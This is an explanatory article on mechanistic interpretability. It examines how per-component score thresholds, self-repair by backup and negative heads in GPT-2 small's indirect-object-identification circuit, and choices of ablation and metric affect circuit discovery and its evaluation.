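# Per-component thresholds in mechanistic interpretability: how self-repair and prompt dependence limit them

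## How components are scored, ranked and selected

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. A language model has hundreds or thousands of parts that might matter for a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, but many of them matter little. Researchers therefore usually begin by scoring each part's contribution to the behaviour, ranking the parts by score, and keeping those above a cut-off for closer study. They call the parts they keep, sometimes together with the connections between them, a circuit.

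This kind of cut-off is a per-component threshold, which keeps or discards each component based only on that component's own score. The method takes little compute and is easy to report, but it relies on the often false assumption that a component that matters will score high when tested alone.

### The residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and process these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model often studied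 in this field, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

No layer overwrites what came before it. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. At the last layer the vector at a given position is therefore

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and each c is the output of one component: a head, an MLP layer or, at a finer grain, a single neuron.

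An attention head computes what it adds to the residual stream in three steps. It first multiplies the residual stream at every position j it can attend to by a matrix, which gives a value vector vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. It then mixes these vectors using its attention weights, which are positive and sum to one: zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Finally, it multiplies the mixture by a second matrix to get its output at position i, hᵢ = W_O zᵢ. In practice, software stacks the mixtures of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals multiplying each head's mixture by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's output.

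To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model rescales it to a standard size using LayerNorm or a similar operation, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Direct effect

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the score of the correct token nearly splits into one term per component. Only the rescaling spoils it, because its divisor depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) adopts, is to hold the divisor at the value it had in the actual run. The direct effect of a component c on the correct token y is then

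DE(c) = w_y · c

where w_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token, with the rescaling folded in. This is the definition that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use. It measures how far the component's output points in the correct token's direction.

Many researchers score a component's contribution to the logit difference by replacing w_y with w_y − w_y′, where y′ is a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", the score measures how much a component raises one name's logit relative to the other's, so a component that raises every name's logit equally scores zero.

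In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model, a list of sentences with invented labels and asked it to label one more. The component contributions added up to the model's margin between the two labels with a mean error of 0.045 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a margin of 2 nats makes a label about seven times as likely as its rival.) The margin averaged 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats and attention in the nine layers before that contributed 0.14, while the late MLP layers reduced the margin by 0.11.

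Direct effect assigns a contribution to whichever component acted last, so measuring what a head does through other components requires an intervention. In the same model, heads in layers 21 to 29 collect the labels and pass them to later components, which then raise the logits. When Gao and Gao changed the prompt to favour the other label, the direct contributions of those layers accounted for 0.36 of a 1.33-nat swing, or 27%. But when they transplanted the outputs of twenty such heads from one prompt to the other, on a different set of prompts, that alone produced 1.08 of a 1.80-nat swing, or 60%.

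### Ablation and patching

An ablation replaces a component's output, lets the rest of the model run on, and records what happens to some measure M of performance, such as the logit difference. The ablation effect is

AE(c) = M(normal run) − M(run with a substitute for c)

so a positive score means that the component was helping. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, mean ablation the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation its output on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda call the mean slightly more principled than zero, since nothing about the value zero marks it as "absent". A vector of zeros may also be something the later layers never met in training, in which case part of the measured damage is shock.

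Even zeroing a head can be implemented incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by that point, so the program removed part of every head's contribution. Huang compared it with a correct version, which zeroes the slice before the mixing, on a task where GPT-2 small has to repeat the last word of a four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked in the top five of both.

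Activation patching takes the replacement activation from a carefully paired prompt, called the counterfactual prompt, which determines what the score measures. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". Patching from the same sentence about the Louvre tests for components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original sentence tests for components that track the language.

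Patching can run in either direction. Call the original prompt clean and its partner corrupted:

Noising score = M(clean) − M(clean run with c from the corrupted run)

Denoising score = M(corrupted run with c from the clean run) − M(corrupted)

Noising tests whether the component's clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that output is sufficient to restore it. The two scores can differ.

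Choosing the measure M requires as much care as choosing the intervention. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. GPT-2 small gets none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy on them, however much it damages the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several measures and ways of corrupting a prompt and concluded that these choices can change the interpretation of the results.

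### From a ranking to a selection

Huang's procedure is a fair example of the next step, which is to choose a rule for stopping, because the 144 numbers are of no use without one.

Huang computed every head's ablation effect on 100 examples, kept the five heads with the highest effects, and measured those five again on 100 fresh examples. The order of the heads stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.974). On the fresh examples, the chosen five had a mean effect of 0.412 nats, against 0.029 for random sets of five. The selection clearly beats chance, but the procedure gives no reason to keep five heads rather than some other number.

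A top-k rule like this sets the number of components to keep in advance. An absolute threshold keeps every component above a set score, so the number kept can change just because the scores change scale. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched heads in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, while it inferred a simple pattern rule from examples. In one group of heads, the five highest scores ran from 1.40 down to 0.25 when the prompt held one example, and from 9.02 down to 1.50 when it held ten. An absolute threshold of 1.0 would keep one head in the first case and at least five in the second. A top-five rule would keep five heads in each case, four of them the same.

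Sometimes the gap between scores is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words, and scored each head by how much more attention it paid to a repeat than to an ordinary earlier word. To be selected, a head needed a ratio above 3 and had to meet two other conditions. Four heads scored between 51 and 146, and the next highest scored 2.7.

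Other researchers keep components until they have accounted for a set fraction of the total effect. In Gao and Gao's Qwen model, 14 heads carry half of the label swing, measured by direct effect, and 46 carry 80%. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) studied how the choice of cut-off changes the circuit in graphs whose edges link a model's internal features, using nine settings of the cumulative cut-offs on each graph. In Gemma-2-2B, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average only a third of their combined edges. Parekh chose the settings to prune different parts of the graph, so this overlap is lower than small adjustments to one cut-off would give.

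A significance threshold selects a head only if its score would be unlikely for a head that did nothing. Testing 144 such heads at the 5% level would let through about seven by chance, so Balogh divided the level by 144 (the Bonferroni correction). Wessel used a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the scores for each pair of prompts, recomputes every head's average and records the largest. This is repeated 5,000 times, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of those maxima exceed. Both methods guard against noise, but neither shows whether the score measures the right thing. One of Balogh's four heads passed every test and later proved to attend to all earlier text, whether or not it was repeated.

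### Precision, recall and the quality of a ranking

Researchers usually grade a selection against a reference circuit, meaning a published circuit for the same behaviour, by counting the components that appear in both.

In an invented example, a model has 144 heads, 26 of which belong to the reference circuit. A method selects 20 heads, and 14 of them are in the reference circuit. Its precision, the share of selected heads that are in the circuit, is 14/20 = 0.70. A random selection would have an expected precision of 26/144, or about 0.18, so the method's precision is almost four times what chance would give. Its recall, the share of reference heads it found, is 14/26 = 0.54, because it missed 12 of the 26.

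Both figures depend on where the list is cut off, whereas ROC-AUC and average precision evaluate the whole ranking. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of wrong heads included as the cut-off moves down the list. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right head ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a random order scores 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the 26 right heads. A random order scores roughly the chance precision, here about 0.18.

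Suppose the 12 missed heads are at ranks 30, 40, 50 and so on to 140. The order within the top 20 is still unspecified, and the two extreme orderings compare as follows.

| Order inside the top 20 | Precision at 20 | Recall at 20 | ROC-AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 right heads, then 6 wrong | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 6 wrong heads, then 14 right | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

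Someone who studies only the six top-ranked heads finds six correct heads in one case and none in the other. Average precision falls by 0.27, but ROC-AUC barely changes because it counts wrong heads as a share of all 118 wrong heads, so six at the top lower it only slightly.

This gets worse as the right heads become rarer. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. If 26 are right, 50 wrong heads outrank all of them, and the other 948 wrong heads rank below them, ROC-AUC is 948/998, or 0.95, which looks excellent. Yet the top 20 contains no right heads, and selecting enough heads to include all 26 gives a precision of 26/76, or 0.34.

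### When removing a head costs nothing

All these measures use the scores without correcting them for self-repair, which distorts them. When a researcher removes one component, the rest of the model may compensate, making the ablation effect smaller than the lost direct effect would predict.

In a toy model invented to show the extreme case, two heads in the same layer, A and B, each add 4 to the logit difference. A later MLP layer subtracts 4 whenever both contributions are present, so the total is 4. Removing either head alone leaves the total at 4, because the other head still adds 4 and the MLP layer no longer subtracts anything. Removing both drops the total to 0. Each head therefore has an ablation effect of zero, though together they produce the whole behaviour. Any positive threshold on single-ablation effects would exclude both heads, and a threshold of zero would include every idle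 component in the model.

Rushing and Nanda measure the compensation by subtraction. Written with losses as positive numbers, their formula is

Self-repair = loss of direct effect − ablation effect

In the toy model, the component has a direct effect of 4, but ablating it has no effect on the output, so self-repair is 4 − 0 = 4, a complete repair. In another example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the output by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. Real cases include the backup heads of GPT-2 small, which contribute more when researchers remove the heads that normally do the job.

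Other scores would identify A and B. Each has a direct effect of 4 and a denoising score of 4, because restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the whole answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR gate, a logic circuit that needs only one of its inputs. But direct effect misses heads that work through others. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude more generally that if the effect of removing A depends on whether B is there, importance is not a property of A alone.

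Even without self-repair, a per-head threshold can miss a group of heads whose individual effects are small. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads one at a time, and none moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, so a threshold of 0.15 would have kept none of them. But the margin rose by 1.90 nats when they jointly ablated the 24 heads that seemed to hold it down, compared with 0.12 nats for 24 random heads. Self-repair may have hidden part of that effect in the single-head tests, but simple addition could also explain it. Seventeen of the 288 heads had individual effects above 0.03 nats in absolute value, so the effects of 24 heads could sum to as much as 2.25 nats.

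## Backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit

The first known case of self-repair came from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each sentence should end with the indirect object (here "Mary"), which has appeared once, rather than the subject ("John"), which has appeared twice.

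The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this.

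### How Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads

Their main tool was path patching, which measures one head's effect on a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the input of a later head. It needs a second sentence, here the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. They reran the original sentence with the chosen head's output taken from the second sentence and every other head held at its original output, and recorded the resulting value at the receiver. In a final run, they set the receiver to that value and recomputed everything after it. When the receiver is the final logits, the result is a direct effect, slightly broader than the dot product defined earlier because it includes any resulting changes in the outputs of later MLP layers.

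They also used knockouts, or mean ablations, which replaced a head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, since a name repeats in all of those sentences.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. From the last position in the sentence, these three name movers attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the representations of many names by each head's weights. For the name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit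 difference, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors from the positions it can attend to. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, and patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". Path patching into the inputs of those four heads then identified the heads that detect the repeated name.

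| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
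| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up part of the loss when the name movers are gone |

Three of these heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their groups, and Wang and colleagues labelled them "fuzzy".

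### The 2% rule

Most of the groups contain several heads doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed other heads like the name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out, heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors.

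"Interpretability in the Wild" used a per-component threshold to decide which backup heads to add to the circuit. Its appendix describes "arbitrarily" keeping the eight heads that belonged to no other group and affected the logit difference by more than 2%, or roughly 0.07 on a logit difference of about 3.5. The main text describes them only as the eight heads with the highest direct influence after the knockout. It doesn't mention that heads from other groups were excluded, which mattered because some S-inhibition heads also contributed positively and already had a place in the circuit.

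A threshold on direct effect selects heads that help, regardless of how they do it. Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 prefers the first "John" and mostly raises the wrong name's logit. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The appendix says this head writes negatively, but the main text says it copies the name.

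The rule also doesn't test whether a head's contribution grew. It measures only the contribution after the knockout, so a head that contributed just as much beforehand would pass. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested for growth by ablating each backup head twice, once with the name movers working and once with them ablated. The ablation effect changed by no more than 0.02 for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers. The clearest growth was in two heads that do not resemble name movers. The effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, so 11.2 went from hurting the answer to helping it. Self-repair may also hide part of a backup head's own ablation effect, but "backup" still looks like a loose description of at least three of the eight heads.

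### The knockout in numbers

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the knockout again, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on their sentences from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. They also added up the direct contributions of each group of heads before and after the removal.

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
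|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers directly contributed 2.52, and removing them lowered the total by 0.28, so the self-repair is 2.24 by Rushing and Nanda's formula. The eight backup heads account for 1.11 of that, or about half. The remaining heads, which include the negative name movers, account for slightly more, 1.16, even though none of them is labeled as a source of repair in the circuit.

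The change in the backup heads offsets part of the loss from removing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to change. That is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, so later components may have made up some of this second loss as well.

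The gradual version of the experiment makes it less likely that the whole effect is a reaction to the unnatural value of zero. When the name movers' outputs were only halved, the backup heads' outputs grew by about 8%, compared with 15% under full removal. Random heads hardly changed in either case. In addition, Wang and colleagues' own knockout used averages instead of zeros.

Gong and colleagues then compared removing heads together with removing them one at a time.

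| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together lowers the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. This is a milder version of what happens with heads A and B in the toy model. For random sets of the same size, the separate effects roughly add up. An average name mover directly contributes 0.84 to the logit difference, but removing it alone lowers the difference by only 0.10. Removing an average backup head alone lowers it by less than 0.05. Removing all eleven still leaves a logit difference of 1.27, about half the original, so these heads are not the only route to the answer.

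### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced much of the repair outside the backup group to the two negative heads. They first studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary web text, where there is usually no indirect object to find.

Their answer was copy suppression, which works in three steps. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier appearance of that word and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

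Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also built a version of the head that could only perform copy suppression, and it preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. Lowering an overconfident guess is usually useful, but in the IOI task the guess is right, so the head looks harmful there.

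This also explains why the negative heads suppress less during the knockout. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which causes the negative heads to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads subtract less and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the part of the negative heads' input that comes from the name movers with a value from a three-name sentence. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the replacement, the gap in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

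To work out how much of the repair this accounts for, they compared each later head's direct contribution before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. A head's share of the self-repair is then

Share(c) = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all components after the name movers. The two negative heads had a combined share of 39%. The denominator is a net change, so any component whose contribution falls makes the other shares larger, and the figure applies to this one task.

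Backup heads raise the logits of the names they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

| | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When name movers are removed |
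|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit | Suppress it less |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit | Copy it more |

The trigger for the backup heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues expected these heads to respond to the direction in the residual stream that directly raises the logit of "Mary". But when they removed that direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads behaved much as before. Some other part of the name movers' output must control the backup heads, and nobody in this line of work has said what that part represents. The "Mary" direction explains only part of the response even in the negative heads.

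Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not come to depend on any of them. Dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. A head that suppresses overconfident copying will produce some self-repair as a by-product, even if the model was never trained to handle damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that the opposition between these heads is already present in the intact model. Dropout could still explain the backup heads.

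### What an ordinary threshold would have kept

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they removed a whole group of heads and searched again. The more usual procedure is to ablate each head once in the intact model and keep the heads with the highest scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements show what that procedure would have found. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences and replaced each head's output on one sentence with its output on the partner sentence, which had three names.

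Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 heads whose removal lowers the logit difference most, which is the size of the published circuit. The selection contains 19 of the 26 published heads, so precision and recall are both 0.73. It includes every head in the four groups that detect the repeated name and pass the signal on. All seven misses are in the last three layers:

- name mover 9.6
- backup heads 9.0, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9
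- both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10

Missing head 9.6 is the most serious mistake. It is one of the three heads that do most to produce the answer, yet patching it raised the logit difference by 0.47, which ranked it 142nd of 144 heads. But restoring its output in a corrupted run had the second-largest effect of any head. The two rankings differ because of interaction effects, where one head's effect depends on the state of the others.

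Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would recover some of the missed heads. Heads 9.6, 10.7, 11.2 and 11.10 have large effects with the wrong sign, so they would rank in the top 14. But this ranking would still leave out at least three backup heads (9.0, 10.2 and 11.9) and the previous-token head 2.2, and it would not show that 9.6 normally helps.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem either. Head 9.0 ranks 128th by signed effect, so a threshold low enough to include it would also include 127 other heads.

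The backup heads rank even lower by Gong and colleagues' single-head scores. They zeroed each head and measured how much the model's whole output distribution changed, regardless of direction. None of the eight backup heads made the top 20. Repeating the ablations with the name movers removed gives a much better ranking, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

### How the circuit became the reference

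The IOI circuit is now the usual benchmark for methods that search for circuits automatically. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the field and uses the circuit's head groups to check that its algorithms work. Researchers also score new ranking methods by how many of the circuit's 26 heads each method recovers.

There are good reasons to judge automated methods against this circuit. Wang and colleagues assigned each head to a group and described what the group does and where in the sentence it acts. They found the circuit by hand, so it does not simply reproduce the output of an automated method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues especially stress the group knockouts, because a circuit built from single-head scores could not have shown that those scores miss backup heads.

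Wang and colleagues also acknowledged the circuit's weaknesses. When every head outside the circuit is ablated, its 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, has a gap of 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit looks at least as good, even though it leaves out the heads that keep the model working after a knockout.

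To catch omissions like this, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should have the same effect on both if the circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed a random set of heads or a whole group. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is still missing something important. It also contains no MLP layers, although knocking out all of them except the first reverses the model's preference, to a logit difference of −1.1.

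The 2% rule matters little for explaining how GPT-2 small completes the sentence. Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads barely changes the circuit's behaviour, and in their tests the two weakest, 9.0 and 11.9, each moved the logit difference by only 0.04. The rule matters much more when the circuit is used to score methods that search for circuits. Eight of the 26 heads counted as correct depend on the rule, each counts as much as a name mover, and a method loses precision if it finds a head just below the cut-off. Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads without using any knockout and found two likely examples of such heads, 11.1 and 11.6, which are not in the published circuit. As a group, the contributions of the five heads their search selected grew more than those of matched controls after the name movers were removed.

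## Testing precision: reference circuits and matched controls

There are two main ways to check whether a method has selected the right heads. The first compares the selection with a reference circuit, such as the 26 IOI heads. The second measures the selected heads again on fresh examples and compares them with heads picked at random, so it needs no reference circuit.

### ACDC's threshold

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) and evaluated it against five known circuits. ACDC selects edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.

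The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. It takes a component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. It replaces what passes along that edge with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's predictions barely change, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
4. It repeats this for every other edge into the component, then moves on to the next component.

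The threshold τ defines "barely". ACDC removes an edge if

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is the part of the graph that remains, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

ACDC differs from a threshold on scores from the intact model because it tests each edge after removing others. Suppose a later neuron switches on if either of two heads feeds it. Removing either edge alone from the intact model has no effect, so both edges score zero and any positive threshold discards both. ACDC discards the first edge it tests. The neuron then depends on the second edge, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which edge of the redundant pair ACDC finds. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result on one of their tasks.

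On the IOI task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all of them in the 26-head reference circuit, for a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.35. None of the nine was a negative name mover. With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and included both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but also heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The comparison cannot show whether those extra heads are ACDC's mistakes or omissions from the reference.

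Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many values of the threshold τ to avoid depending on a single one. Each run gives one point on the ROC curve, and the area under the curve measures the method's performance over the whole range.

| Task | Edges replaced with corrupted values | Edges replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than (complete a span of years with a later year) | 0.853 | 0.701 |
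| Compiled model that computes proportions | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled model that reverses a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The last two models are tiny transformers that a program called tracr builds from a known algorithm, so their correct circuits are known for certain. ACDC recovers these circuits perfectly when it replaces activations with zeros, but badly when it uses corrupted values. On GPT-2 small, corrupted values work better. (Conmy and colleagues interpolated pessimistically between points on the curves, which helps explain how an area can fall below 0.5.) Using the logit difference instead of KL divergence as the measure of damage also lowered the IOI figure from 0.869 to 0.589.

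They also tested a top-k rule, which scores each component once using gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Its area under the curve was 0.668 when graded on IOI components instead of edges, against 0.880 for ACDC. ACDC tests edges in sequence, which probably explains some of that gap, but the top-k rule also estimated effects that ACDC measured directly.

Conmy and colleagues warned that their "ground truth" was unreliable. Their IOI reference has 1,041 edges. They built it by joining every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, and by adding connections to the MLP layers. Many of the edges therefore come from a diagram of head groups, not from tests of individual edges.

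### A recent ranking of the IOI heads

Researchers still use the 26 heads to grade new methods. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads without counterfactual prompts. They wrote 100 IOI sentences in five paraphrases each and computed the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. After averaging over the paraphrases, they looked within each layer for the few gradient directions the sentences shared. A head ranks high if it accounts for a large share of those directions and its layer's gradients point the same way across sentences.

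| Heads kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The expected precision of a random selection is 0.18. Average precision over the whole ranking was 0.66, and it stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 as the number of paraphrases varied from 2 to 15.

These results are far better than chance but not the best available. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported an average precision of 0.69 for their method and 0.86 to 0.89 for versions of edge attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients and does need paired prompts. Even with the one-at-a-time patching scores of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 19 of the 26 heads made the same cut-off, against 16 here, though the two groups used different prompts.

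Which heads each method misses is more informative than the totals. One-at-a-time patching missed only heads in the last three layers. The gradient method has nearly the opposite weakness, since it gives the three name movers an average rank of 2.3 but has trouble isolating the induction and duplicate-token heads earlier in the model. Two methods with similar precision can therefore give quite different accounts of how the model does the task.

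Circuit discovery methods often have trouble with backup and negative heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) attributes its method's higher ROC-AUC to finding these heads, which the competing algorithms struggled to identify.

### High overlap with low faithfulness

Even a selection that agrees well with the reference may not reproduce the behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested this by running GPT-2 small on clean prompts while replacing everything outside the selected circuit with values from corrupted prompts. They scored the result as

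Faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model given the corrupted input.

They used edge attribution patching's ranking for IOI to find the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference components. Its faithfulness was 0. The same procedure on the Greater-Than task gave a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.51.

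This can happen because the overlap count treats all components as equal and ignores how they connect. A circuit may contain the right heads but lack an edge they need. On a subject-verb agreement task, edge attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues think one missing edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, largely caused this.

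They also ran circuits for different tasks on one another's prompts. Overlap predicted faithfulness well overall, with a correlation of 0.86, but the prediction is easy when two circuits share almost everything or almost nothing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results.

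Overlap is still useful because a faithful circuit can be incomplete, as the 13-head IOI circuit was. Such a circuit may even outperform the full model because it leaves out the negative heads. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues selected edges by the absolute size of their scores. They suggest that overlap with a trusted circuit could measure completeness, but a trustworthy circuit is hard to find.

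### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Faithfulness has its own problem, which is that it depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind every such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
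- what value to substitute
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every edge between the remaining heads intact, including edges outside the circuit. Ablating those edges too is a stricter test, because information can then travel only along the edges in the circuit.

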